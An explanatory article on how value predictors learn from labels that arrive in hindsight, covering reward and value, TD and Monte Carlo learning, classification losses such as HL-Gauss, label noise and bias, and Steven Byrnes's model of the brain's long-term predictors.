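# Training value predictors on labels known in hindsight, and where an AI system's labels could come from

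## What a value predictor is and why its labels come late

A value predictor is a learned function that estimates, before the outcome is known, how well a situation, thought or plan will turn out. Game-playing programs use value predictors to compare possible moves, and in some theories of the brain, particular circuits do the same job. The estimates are useless at first, and training improves them by comparing them with labels, the answers that arrive later. For much of what people might want a machine to do well, it is unclear where those labels would come from.

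At move 20 of a chess game, strong players can disagree about who stands better, but at the end anyone who knows the rules can tell the result. A programmer can therefore take the record of a finished game and label the position at move 20 with the result. After doing this for many thousands of games, the programmer can train a function to predict the result from the position alone. That function can then give an estimate at move 20 of a new game, before the result is known. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives chess as one of its first examples of learning to predict, alongside rain and the stock market, and describes the eventual outcome as "what the prediction should have been".

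A few lines of code can recognise checkmate, but judging a position at move 20 takes years of study or a lot of computation. The approach depends on this difference in difficulty, because it uses a simple test at the end of the game to train a finer estimate for positions in the middle.

### Reward and value

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions have good results. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard formulation, in which time runs in discrete steps. At step *t* the agent receives a representation of the state of its environment, *s*ₜ, and takes an action, *a*ₜ. One step later it receives a reward, *r*ₜ₊₁, which is a real number, and enters a new state.

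A reward applies to a single step, while the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state to the end.

V(*s*ₜ) = E[*r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + … + *r*_T]

Here E is the average over possible futures, and T is the last step. Many versions also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor, but a game of limited length doesn't need one. Suppose a chess program receives 0 for every ordinary move and for a draw, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A position from which it wins 50 percent of its games, draws 30 percent and loses 20 percent then has a value of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The reward at move 20 is 0 whether the position is good or bad. For nearly the whole game, the reward for the next move gives the program no reason to prefer one move to another, so it needs an estimate of value.

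In *The "Long-Term Predictor", and TD Learning* (2024 revision), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "reward" in a different sense, as a synonym for "ground truth for what the value function should be right now". This kind of reward already takes the future into account. When an animal first smells food, its textbook reward could be zero because it hasn't eaten anything, but its reward in Byrnes's sense could be high because its prospects have improved.

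In some settings the two usages barely differ. Byrnes's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose only nonzero reward is the +1 or −1 it receives at the end of each game. The textbook gives every earlier move a reward of 0, while Byrnes would give those moves no reward at all. Under both usages, only the final result provides information about how the game went.

### Labels and errors

Training the chess judge on finished games is supervised learning. The data come in pairs, and the learner has to predict the second item, called the label, from the first. The error signal is the label minus the prediction, and training shrinks that error by adjusting the learner's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

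Suppose the function outputs 0.3 for a position and White goes on to win. The label is +1, the error is +0.7, and the adjustment raises the output for this position and similar ones. If White had lost, the label would have been −1, the error would have been −1.3, and the adjustment would have lowered the output. One game is weak evidence of a position's value, since players sometimes win from bad positions. Over many games, the upward and downward adjustments roughly cancel once the output is near the average result for similar positions.

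A label like this corrects the judgement but doesn't show which move the player should have made. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety 4: The Short-Term Predictor* (2026 revision), Byrnes explains that the training signal in supervised learning contains the output that would have been right, whereas in reinforcement learning it contains only the information that things went badly, so the learner has to find something better by trial and error. His example is a mathematician whose latest attempt at a proof has failed, and nothing in the brain or the outside world supplies the step that would have worked. But the failure does provide a label for the mathematician's earlier confidence that the approach was promising, which was an estimate of value. Labels known in hindsight can therefore train a predictor to judge plans, even in fields where hindsight cannot supply a better plan.

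The labels come late because a value predictor estimates something that has not happened yet. Sutton distinguishes problems where we learn all at once whether a prediction was correct from those where we find out more than one step later, with partial evidence along the way. He thinks the second kind is more common in practice. His examples include chess and a forecast made on Monday for Saturday's weather.

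Some labels come too late to be useful. The ultimate measure of an animal's decision is its effect on inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of the animal's genes end up in later generations). Byrnes points out that the true figure could only be calculated many generations later. An essay in the magazine Asterisk says that an animal that had to learn from this measure would die or fail to mate before it could learn anything. According to the essay, animals instead evolved intermediate signals, such as the pleasantness of food and warmth, which come soon enough to learn from. These signals track survival only loosely, and some version of this drawback applies whenever an earlier stand-in replaces a distant outcome, in a brain or a machine.

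### What will happen, and whether it is good

A second kind of label, whatever the senses register next, also arrives after the prediction and takes no extra work to obtain. Byrnes gives the example of opening a closet door and knowing immediately that somebody has oiled the hinge. The brain had predicted a certain sound and feel, the door sounded and felt different, and the mismatch updates the brain's model. A new label of this kind arrives every fraction of a second, and Byrnes thinks this predictive learning gives the brain far more information than everything else it learns from.

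Predictive learning produces a world-model, the agent's learned representation of how things work, itself included. The agent builds its thoughts and plans out of this model, but the entries are not marked as good or bad, and more predictive learning will not mark them. Byrnes gives the example of a person who can predict that she will sing and then sing, or predict that she will dance and then dance. The prediction error is zero either way, so the error cannot be used to choose between them. In another post, *Thoughts on Safety in Predictive Learning*, Byrnes keeps reinforcement learning out of sensory processing for a related reason. Reinforcement learning is for making decisions, and he does not think that part of the brain is supposed to decide anything.

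Someone has to decide which outcomes are good before a predictor can learn value, and this is compatible with Sutton's view that prediction learning has the advantage of taking its training examples straight from ordinary sensory input, with no special teacher. One of his examples is predicting whether a chess position leads to a win. The final board shows whether White gave checkmate, so a predictor of White's checkmates needs no other teacher. It becomes a value predictor only when someone decides that a win for White counts as +1 and a loss as −1. If the signs were swapped, the same games would train an equally accurate value predictor for a player who wants to lose, and nothing in the records favours one choice over the other. The choice is easy to overlook in chess because the convention is so familiar, but no rulebook defines a win for a robot tidying a kitchen.

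Byrnes raises the same issue about the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. Neuroscientists widely agree that it does supervised learning, and Byrnes often meets the explanation that its synapses change when there is a "motor error". He asks who decides what counts as a motor error. He proposes instead that the cerebellum learns to predict signals travelling elsewhere in the nervous system and sends them a fraction of a second early, so the label is the real signal when it arrives. He has run no simulations of this and allows that he could be wrong. A predictor trained this way gets its labels by waiting for the next signal, without the circuit, person or program that would be needed to issue verdicts such as "clumsy" or "well done".

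### A part that learns and a part that supplies the labels

In *Two Subsystems* (2026 revision), Byrnes divides the human brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Its adjustable parameters start out random, and its first outputs are useless to the animal. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution has largely fixed its wiring, and one of its jobs is to send rewards and labels to the Learning Subsystem. The value predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, are in the Learning Subsystem, and each trains on its own signal from the Steering Subsystem.

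The division is meant to explain how similar learning machinery does such different things. Byrnes compares a human cortex with a squirrel's. If both run roughly the same kind of algorithm, much of the difference in what they learn could come from the signals that steer them. A human brainstem might reward high social status, for example, while a squirrel's might reward burying nuts in autumn. He calls this oversimplified. The idea is less speculative for machines, since the same learning algorithm can become very good at chess or Go depending on the reward and sensory data that programmers give it. For the brain, even the sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

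Byrnes is mainly interested in machines. He thinks developers may one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, on principles like the brain's. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety Series Just Finished*, he writes that it would differ from any known algorithm but have much in common with model-based reinforcement learning in the respects that matter for safety. An agent of that type learns from reward and uses a world-model to work out what a plan would lead to before acting on it. Byrnes has in mind an "actor-critic" version, in which one component proposes plans and another, the value predictor, scores them. He adds that the value function would be multi-dimensional, scoring each plan on several qualities at once.

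Many researchers doubt Byrnes's forecast that large language models will not scale to general intelligence. The Asterisk essay concedes that if he is wrong, his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. But any system that trains a value predictor by supervised learning needs a source of labels, whether or not the forecast is right.

That leaves the questions of how a predictor can learn from a label that arrives long after the estimate, and who or what should issue the label when the agent is a machine. Both date back at least to *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (1989), which opens by noting that most neural network research assumed a teacher who knew enough to supply the desired outputs, while other work asked where the training information might come from. The paper adds that delays between actions and their consequences are particularly hard to handle with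 supervised learning. Researchers have since done a great deal of mathematical work on the first question. The second is unusually easy to answer in chess and Go, because the rules determine who won. Elsewhere, possible sources of labels include people who label video, automatic checks on finished work, and engineered copies of innate drives.

Byrnes calls a label issued after the event "ground truth in hindsight". Training treats the label as the correct answer, but despite the name, it may be false. In Byrnes's own model of the brain, the signal is sometimes only a copy of the predictor's own output, which the innate circuits send back because they have no better signal.

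Chance errors in the labels tend to average out, but a predictor learns consistent errors. Suppose a clerk records every drawn chess game as a win for White. Positions from which White wins 20 percent of games, draws 50 percent and loses 30 percent have a true value to White of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, but the clerk's labels average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A predictor trained on these labels will settle near 0.4, and more games from the same clerk will only bring it closer to that number, so it will rate slightly bad positions as good.

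## How a predictor learns from a label that arrives after its guess

Someone labeling chess positions after a game can work from the written moves, but an agent that learns as it acts has to keep its own record, because the situation has already changed by the time the label arrives. In Byrnes's first example, someone on a golf course shouts "Fore!" and about half a second later a ball hits a player in the face. After this has happened often enough, the player flinches at the shout.

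Byrnes attributes the flinch to what he calls a short-term predictor. It receives context, meaning any signals that might help with the prediction, such as sounds, sights and the knowledge that a game of golf is under way. From these it estimates the chance of a blow as a number between 0 and 1. A fraction of a second later, the label arrives on a separate input, 1 if a blow landed and 0 if none did. The predictor's parameters then change so that its next guess in a similar context will be closer. The context signals don't have to be chosen carefully, because training leaves the useless ones with little influence.

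A fixed reflex could do part of this job. An object that grows rapidly in the field of view is probably about to hit, and a circuit that detects this growth would work from birth, whereas a predictor must first learn from a few blows. But the predictor can learn cues that no ancestor met, such as the low roof of a particular cave. It can also use patterns the brain has learned, such as the look of a golf swing. Byrnes argues that the genome could not connect a reflex to such a pattern because it cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent it.

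### Pairing the label with the earlier context

When the ball hits, the shout is over, and the system's inputs are the sting and the sight of the ball. If it adjusted its parameters using those inputs, it would learn that pain accompanies a blow, and its guess would come too late to help. To guess in time, it has to apply the label to the inputs from half a second earlier and compare the label with the guess it made then.

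A computer can do this by saving the inputs and the guess from time *t* in a list, then looking up that entry when the label arrives at time *t* + *d*. Another method uses less memory by storing one number per input, called an eligibility trace, which jumps when the input is active and then fades. The update uses the trace in place of the current input. This method doesn't require knowing the delay, but it is less exact. A sound 0.1 seconds before the blow gets more credit than a shout 0.5 seconds before it, even if the shout is the real cue.

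The pairing also determines how early the guess comes. In Byrnes's simplest sketch, the system finds context signals that are unusually likely to be active 0.3 seconds before the label and connects them to the output, so the output comes about 0.3 seconds before the event. Predicting an outcome weeks away requires other methods.

### The update rule

In the simplest predictor, each input has a weight, and the guess is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. When the label arrives, each weight changes by this rule:

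new weight = old weight + learning rate × (label − guess) × earlier input

The term in brackets is the error signal. It is multiplied by the earlier input, so a weight doesn't change if its input was 0, because that input contributed nothing to the guess. The learning rate is a constant that sets the size of the step.

Suppose the shout is the only input, its value is 1 whenever it occurs, and a blow always follows. The learning rate is 0.2. The weight starts at 0, so the first guess is 0 and the error is 1. The weight rises by 0.2 × 1 × 1, which makes the second guess 0.2. The error is now 0.8, so the weight rises by 0.16 and the third guess is 0.36. Each update reduces the error by a fifth, so after *n* labels the guess is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.89 after ten.

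The example can also include a barking dog that has nothing to do with golf balls. A blow follows only when there is a shout, but the dog barks half the time whether or not a blow follows. There are then four equally common cases: shout and bark, bark alone, shout alone, and silence. Running through them in that order, with both weights starting at 0, gives the following results.

| Rounds of four cases | Weight of the shout | Weight of the bark |
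|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The bark gains weight at first because a blow followed it and the rule raises every active weight equally. When a bark then occurs without a blow, the error is negative and the bark's weight falls. Meanwhile the shout's weight grows, so when both sounds occur the guess is already close to 1 and the small remaining error adds little to the bark's weight. With more rounds the shout's weight approaches 1 and the bark's approaches 0.

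This works only because each sound sometimes occurs without the other. If the shout and the bark had always occurred together, both weights would have settled at 0.5, and a shout alone would produce a guess of 0.5. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit those labels perfectly, so more labels for the two sounds together would not correct the mistake.

Neural networks have far more parameters, arranged in layers, but the same principle applies. Each parameter changes in proportion to the error and to how much a small change in that parameter would have moved the guess. In the simple predictor, that second quantity is the input.

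### What the loss makes the predictor estimate

Most situations can turn out in more than one way, so their labels vary and no single guess can match them all. The loss, which is the formula that scores each guess against its label and that training minimizes, determines where the guess settles. The rule above follows from squared error, (label − guess)², because each update is a step down the slope of half that quantity.

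Suppose a plan pays 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The best single guess of its payoff is the mean, 10, under squared error and the median, 0, under absolute error, which is the distance between label and guess. An agent that valued plans by their medians would reject this one in favour of a certain 5. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) advise in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* against training on absolute error for this reason.

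A loss can also punish low guesses more than high ones. Suppose the guess moves up by 0.9 of a small step whenever the label is above it, and down by 0.1 of a step whenever the label is below. It stops drifting where nine labels in ten fall below it, because nine short steps down then cancel one long step up. That point is the 90th percentile, an example of a quantile. (If the steps also grow with the size of the error, the guess settles at a related value, the expectile.)

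A needless flinch is less harmful than a ball in the face, so the golfer benefits from a loss that penalizes missed blows more than false alarms. With yes-or-no labels, the 0.9 setting makes the predictor fire whenever the chance of a blow is above 10 percent. Byrnes adds that many predictors of the same signal, each with a different asymmetry, could together represent the whole distribution of likely outcomes.

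Classification is another way to get the whole spread. The programmer divides the range of possible values into bins, and the predictor outputs a probability for each bin. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is large when the predictor gave little probability to the bins where the label falls. Multiplying each bin's central value by its probability and adding the results gives a single guess. *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (Imani and White, 2018) proposed training this way even when only the mean is wanted.

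The programmer still has to turn each label into target probabilities. If the bins are centred on 0.3 and 0.4, one-hot encoding treats a label of 0.37 as 0.4, which loses information. Two-hot encoding puts 30 percent on the 0.3 bin and 70 percent on the 0.4 bin, so that the mean is exactly 0.37. HL-Gauss, the method from Imani and White, spreads the label over several neighbouring bins in a bell curve.

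The bins can only show the spread of the labels that the predictor received. If those labels are final results, a predictor can put half its probability near 0 and half near 1 for a game that could go either way. If each label is an estimate of the average outcome, the predictor mostly spreads its probability over the bins close to that estimate.

### Classification against regression

For years, researchers usually trained value functions by regression, using squared error on a single predicted number. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) tested whether classification would do better. They had noticed that networks trained by classification, such as language models, reliably improve with size, while value functions trained by regression often do not. They switched the loss in existing agents to cross-entropy with HL-Gauss targets and left the rest of each set-up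 largely unchanged.

| Task | HL-Gauss compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Atari games, one agent per game | squared error | about 30% |
| Atari, one agent for many games or variants | earlier methods, mainly squared error | 1.8 to 2.1 times the score |
| Wordle, learned from recorded games | squared error | 40% |
| Simulated robot lifting 17 kitchen objects | squared error | 67% higher peak |
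| Chess without search | one-hot bins | 70%, measured on the gap to the Stockfish engine |

The chess result does not show how bins compare with regression, since both versions used bins. The other gains are large, but bins alone do not explain them. In the single-game Atari tests, two-hot encoding did worse than squared error, and a network that produced probabilities over bins but was trained on squared error did no better than an ordinary network.

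Most of these agents learned from labels that changed during training, because the labels included the network's own later estimates and assumed that the agent would pick the best-looking action. When Farebrother and colleagues trained predictors to estimate the value of the fixed behaviour that had generated the data, most of classification's advantage vanished. A recorded final result does not change either, so classification may offer less with labels of that kind. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary regression in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* and concluded that the benefit comes from easier optimisation and owes little to the extra information in a distribution.

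Cross-entropy also has theoretical support. Ayoub and colleagues show that a predictor's mean absolute error limits how much an agent can lose by acting on its predictions, and that this limit is tighter than the one from root-mean-square error. If a predictor is off by 0.5 in one situation out of a hundred and right in the rest, its mean absolute error is 0.005 and its root-mean-square error is 0.05. Squared error thus gives rare mistakes like this one more weight than their effect on decisions justifies. Like squared error, cross-entropy trains the predictor toward the mean, but it keeps the absolute error smaller in problems where the best policy nearly always succeeds. The experiments by Ayoub and colleagues covered one task, balancing a pendulum. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, prove similar advantages in several settings.

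*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as widely adopted for agents that learn from stored experience. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) uses it to keep the learning signal consistent when one agent learns many tasks.

Simply replacing squared error with a classification loss does not always work. In *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Tarasov, Brilliantov and Kharlapenko (2024) made this change in three algorithms that learn from fixed datasets. On a set of simulated locomotion tasks, the average score of ReBRAC barely changed, from 81.2 to 80.6, but IQL fell from 74.1 to 61.6 and LB-SAC from 74.9 to 57.8. Tuning the bin settings raised IQL to 70.9 and LB-SAC to 69.6, still below their scores with squared error. The researchers suspect that ReBRAC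 was less affected because it relies mainly on staying close to the actions in the data, and less on its value function.

Another difficulty is that the programmer has to set the range of the bins before knowing what values will occur. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) explain in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* that a narrow range cuts off extreme labels and a wide one makes every bin coarse. Their algorithm, which adjusts the range during training, matched fixed-range HL-Gauss on most control tasks and beat it on some.

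*Start Classifying* (2026) reports the test closest to plain hindsight labels. A language model writes out solutions to maths problems, and an automatic checker marks each final answer 1 or 0. Partway through a solution, a value predictor estimates how likely the final answer is to be right. With a 7-billion-parameter model, switching the predictor from squared error to HL-Gauss raised average accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 15.88 to 18.74 percent. Switching from squared error to one-hot bins lowered it to 14.86 percent.

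The researchers also sampled 256 continuations from each of many half-finished solutions to estimate the true chance of success. The predictor trained on squared error was overconfident about solutions that would probably fail. Where the true chance was below one half, its Brier score (a measure of probability error, where lower is better) was 0.296, compared with 0.121 for HL-Gauss. The labels came from a checker, but the language model changed during training, so the success rate that the predictor had to estimate changed too. *Start Classifying* acknowledges that squared error is still a valid way to estimate the mean, and presents the gain as better optimisation and calibration. All its models are Qwen models with between 4 and 7 billion parameters.

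### Noisy, biased and missing labels

Whatever the loss, the predictor can only learn from the labels it gets. Random errors in the labels average out slowly as labels accumulate. The average of *n* independent labels has a typical error of *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the typical error of one label. If *s* is 0.5, the average of a hundred labels has a typical error of 0.05, and ten thousand labels reduce it to 0.005.

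The update rule does not get that far with a fixed learning rate, because it gives recent labels more weight. At a rate of 0.2, the latest label has a weight of 0.2 in the guess, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. The guess keeps wobbling by about a third of *s* however long training lasts. A rate of 0.02 cuts the wobble to a tenth of *s*, but the guess needs about 114 labels, instead of 11, to cover 90 percent of the distance to a new value.

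The remaining noise is more harmful when an agent uses the guesses to choose between plans. Suppose ten plans are each worth 0.5, and the guesses have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten guesses will average about 0.65, so an agent that picks the plan with the highest guess will usually get less than it predicted.

Farebrother and colleagues tested noise by adding a random amount between 0 and a chosen maximum to every reward in recorded Atari games. Scores fell more slowly for agents trained with HL-Gauss than for those trained with squared error. But the added amounts were never negative, so they also raised the average reward, which means the experiment tested noise and bias together.

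Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels have a similar effect. If a clerk flips one label in ten at random, a plan that succeeds with probability *p* gets an average label of 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which equals 0.1 + 0.8*p*. A plan that is certain to succeed scores 0.9, and one with a 30 percent chance scores 0.34. Every estimate moves towards 0.5, but the plans stay in the right order.

Label errors can change the ranking of plans when they depend on the plan. Say one plan is worth 0.6 and another 0.5, and a reviewer consistently adds 0.2 to the second because its write-up sounds confident. The predictor will learn to rate the second plan at 0.7, and the agent will choose the worse plan. Switching between squared error and cross-entropy makes no difference, since both train the predictor toward the mean of the labels, which includes the reviewer's error.

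The effect of a missing label depends on how the system handles it. On the golf course, the absence of a blow is a label of 0. But work that a human reviewer hasn't looked at has no label, and counting it as 0 would be a mistake. Suppose every plan of some type succeeds, but reviewers check only 60 percent of them. A system that records the rest as failures will learn to predict 0.6 for such plans, while one that skips the update when there is no label will learn to predict 1. A system makes the same mistake if it records a lie as honesty because nobody caught it.

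Skipping examples that have no label is safe only if whether a label is missing is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose that 50 of 100 plans succeed, and reviewers label all 50 successes but only 10 of the failures. The average label is then 50/60, or about 0.83, even though only half the plans succeeded.

Some situations never get labels, so the predictor's guess about them depends on what it learned elsewhere. In the case where shout and bark always came together, the predictor gave 0.5 for a shout alone. That number reflects the starting weights and the update rule, and the predictor had never received a label for a shout alone. The guess looks the same as one backed by thousands of labels, so a programmer can check it only by getting labels for shouts without barks.

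## Predicting outcomes that are far away

The golfer who flinches needs a record of only the last half second. But a baker finds out an hour after mixing the dough whether it was too wet, and a student may wait years to find out whether a university course was a good choice. Two basic ways to train a predictor across delays like these are to keep the records until the result is in, or to correct each estimate with a later one from the same predictor.

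### Waiting for the result

A programmer who labels every position in a finished chess game with the result is using the first method. If rewards also arrive along the way, the label for step *t* is the total of all the rewards that followed:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ*r*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₃ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹*r*_T

Researchers call this total the Monte Carlo return. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the label.

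The longer the delay before a reward, the closer the discount factor γ has to be to 1. If each step lasts 0.3 seconds, ten minutes is 2,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten minutes away adds about two billionths of its size to the label, which is far too little to learn from. At γ = 0.9995, it adds about 37 percent of its size.

A Monte Carlo label contains only rewards that the agent actually received, and every step gets its label at the same time. But the system has to store every context and guess until the end, and it learns nothing in the meantime. Sutton compares the methods on a week of forecasts for Saturday's weather, and points out that waiting for Saturday takes more storage during the week and more computing at once at the end. Some tasks, such as keeping a house tidy, never end, so somebody has to choose a cut-off before the rewards can be added up.

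### Using a later estimate as the label

Suppose a forecaster gives Saturday a 50 percent chance of rain on Monday and an 80 percent chance on Tuesday. Tuesday's figure can already serve as a label for Monday's, with an error of +0.3. This is temporal-difference learning, or TD learning. In its one-step form, the label is

*r*ₜ₊₁ + γV(*s*ₜ₊₁)

Here V(*s*ₜ₊₁) is the predictor's own estimate one step later, used in place of all the rewards still to come. Researchers call this kind of label bootstrapped. The same update rule as before then adjusts the predictor's parameters.

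The later estimate is based on slightly more information because one more reward has arrived, according to lecture slides from NTNU, a Norwegian university. The slides credit Barto with describing the method as "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". The idea goes back at least to Samuel's 1959 checkers program. According to Sutton, the program compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one.

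A small example shows how differently the two methods use a result to update the values of earlier situations. An agent always passes through situations A, B and C in that order, and then the episode ends with a reward of 1. There are no other rewards and no discount. All three values start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

With Monte Carlo labels, every situation gets the label 1 at the end of the first episode, so all three values rise to 0.5. After the second episode they are all 0.75.

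With one-step TD learning, the agent updates each value as it moves on. In the first episode, the labels for A and B are the values of B and C, which are both 0, so A and B don't change. C has a label of 1 and rises to 0.5. In the second episode, A again gets a label of 0, B gets a label of 0.5 and rises to 0.25, and C rises to 0.75.

| After episode | Monte Carlo (A, B, C) | One-step TD (A, B, C) |
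|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.13, 0.50, 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 | 0.31, 0.69, 0.94 |

The value of A passes 0.9 after four episodes with Monte Carlo labels and after nine with TD labels. In a chain of 2,000 steps, TD labels would not change the first situation's value until the 2,000th episode. Updating in reverse order helps a lot, because C's new value can then correct B's, and B's can correct A's, within one episode. But the system then has to store the whole episode, so it loses one of the advantages of not waiting for the outcome.

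### Variance and bias

The chain makes TD learning look worse than it usually is, because the outcome never varies. A chess program might reach a new position, move into one it knows well, and happen to win. It had won 100 earlier games from the familiar position and lost 900, so it valued that position at −0.8.

The Monte Carlo label for the new position is +1. The bootstrapped label is −0.8, which is much closer to the true value if the program would always make the same move. It draws on all the earlier games from the familiar position, and averaging over 1,000 games reduces the typical error from 0.6 for a single result to about 0.02.

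The variance, which measures this kind of scatter, tends to grow with the delay because a Monte Carlo return includes the randomness of every step. If each reward contains an independent random error of typical size 1, the sum of 100 rewards has a typical error of 10.

Bootstrapped labels have less variance but more bias, meaning errors that are consistently in one direction. If the chess program had never encountered the second position and its untrained estimate was 0, the label for the first position would be 0 whether the program won or lost. The labels for A in the A, B, C chain are too low for the same reason, though this bias shrinks as the later value estimates become more accurate.

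Bootstrapping has another bias, which more training does not reduce. It assumes that the later context contains everything relevant to the outcome. Suppose a cook uses fresh fish for half of his dinners and spoiled fish for the rest, and the finished plates look identical. The guests are well the next day after the fresh fish (label 1) and ill after the spoiled fish (label 0). A predictor given only the plate will learn to give it 0.5. One-step TD learning uses that value as the label for the choice of fish, so both choices end up at 0.5. Monte Carlo labels give 1 for fresh fish and 0 for spoiled.

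Sutton argues that for most real prediction problems, TD methods predict more accurately than methods that wait for the final outcome. His proofs cover special cases, and in the fish example the later estimate can't fully replace the final outcome as a label. This is a good reason to use at least some labels from the final outcome when training an AI system to avoid hidden harm.

### Mixing the two labels

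A programmer doesn't have to choose one method outright. The mixed label *L*ₜ uses a number λ between 0 and 1:

*L*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + γ[(1 − λ)V(*s*ₜ₊₁) + λ*L*ₜ₊₁]

At the last step, the label is the final reward, and the programmer can work backwards from there through the episode. If λ is 0, the formula gives the one-step TD label, and if λ is 1, it gives the Monte Carlo return. Values in between combine part of the real outcome with estimates at each step.

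In the A, B, C chain with λ = 0.5, the first episode's labels are 0.25 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. After two episodes, with labels computed at the end of each, the values are about 0.31, 0.50 and 0.75. The outcome has affected A's value, though less than it would with Monte Carlo labels.

An eligibility trace, the fading record from the golf example, produces almost the same updates without storing the episode. The learner applies each new one-step error in full to the latest estimate and in part to earlier ones, with the share multiplied by γλ for each step back. It can therefore get much of the benefit of waiting for later results while still updating its estimates at every step.

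Even with a suitable label, learning can be very slow. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* describes an unstructured neural network that learned to predict the margin of victory. It needed 659,000 training games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public-domain program. The researchers found that giving the network a suitable structure and changing how they trained it made learning far more efficient.

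An agent with a world-model can also estimate a distant outcome by simulating it. AIhub's *The successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) explains the trade-off between this and using a value function. A world-model learns to predict one step at a time, so the agent has to run it many times to look far ahead. A value function learns the long-range prediction during training, so afterwards the agent needs only one evaluation. With a world-model, predicting an outcome ten minutes away at 0.3 seconds per step takes 2,000 simulated steps for every plan the agent considers.

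AIhub adds that TD learning can make long-range predictions of quantities other than reward. Byrnes uses it this way in his theory of the brain, and his first example is unrelated to how good a plan is.

### Byrnes's long-term predictor

Digestive enzymes are more useful if the body starts making them before food arrives. Byrnes, who says he knows nothing about enzymes, uses this as a toy example to introduce what he calls a long-term predictor. This predictor consists of a short-term predictor, like the one for flinching, and an innate circuit in the Steering Subsystem that sends labels back to it.

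The short-term predictor outputs a rate of enzyme production, and its label arrives 0.3 seconds later. The innate circuit determines the label by three rules:

- Most of the time, it adopts the predictor's output as the actual production rate and sends the same number back as the label.
- If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, the circuit turns production up and sends the higher rate as the label.
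- If production has been high for a long time and no food has come, the circuit turns production down and sends the lower rate as the label.

Byrnes calls the first setting defer-to-predictor mode and the other two overrides. During an override, the innate circuit uses its own signal instead of the predictor's. He suspects a real brain would blend the two signals, but an all-or-nothing switch is easier to follow.

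The label for the predictor's output at any moment is the override 0.3 seconds later, if there is one, and otherwise the predictor's own output 0.3 seconds later. In the second case, the label is bootstrapped, with no discount and no added reward. Training pushes the output just before an override toward the override's value, and each earlier output toward the one after it. The predictor therefore learns to output the value of the next override, even if that override is ten minutes away. If that value is uncertain, the output settles at its average.

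The predictor's new output is the label for its old one, so if it output anything for nine minutes and jumped to the right answer just before the meal, the jump would create an error. With enough repetitions, correcting such errors spreads the right answer back to the earliest moment when the context makes it predictable. The corrections only go from later estimates to earlier ones. For example, if somebody on the way to a restaurant learns that it has closed, the predicted need for enzymes falls, and the new estimate corrects the old one.

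Learning is simpler when the context stays the same. Byrnes imagines an ancient worm digging in the seabed for many minutes while nothing around it changes. Its predictor's inputs stay the same, so its output also stays the same and matches the label. Then an override arrives and changes the parameters. The next time the worm digs in the same conditions, the output will be different from the first minute onward, because the predictor computes the same function of the same inputs throughout.

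Byrnes thinks exposure therapy may work this way in people. He quotes the therapist David Burns, whose drama teacher cured his fear of heights in high school by having him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder. Burns was terrified for more than ten minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished. On Byrnes's account, learned predictors kept producing the fear until an innate circuit in the brainstem overrode them and reset the body to calm. The override created an error signal that changed the predictors, so Burns was no longer afraid of heights. In an earlier version of the post, Byrnes admitted that the story feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he thinks it is right. The anecdote fits the model, but it doesn't show whether an override or some other process ended the fear.

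### How a plan in mind shortens the delay

Value predictors, in this theory, work like the enzyme predictor. Byrnes describes feeling cold downstairs, having the idea of putting on a cosy sweater, and walking upstairs to get it. Once he is wearing it, innate circuits for warmth and touch send a positive override. No override arrives during the thirty seconds it takes to get there, so the Steering Subsystem uses the predictor's positive estimate instead, which keeps him walking.

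The A, B, C chain suggests that a person should need a great many trips before the bottom of the stairs acquires any value, since thirty seconds is a hundred time steps at 0.3 seconds each. Byrnes extends the problem to a holiday planned a month in advance. He puts the number of steps at roughly ten million, which is far more than the number of holidays anyone takes before learning that planning one is worthwhile.

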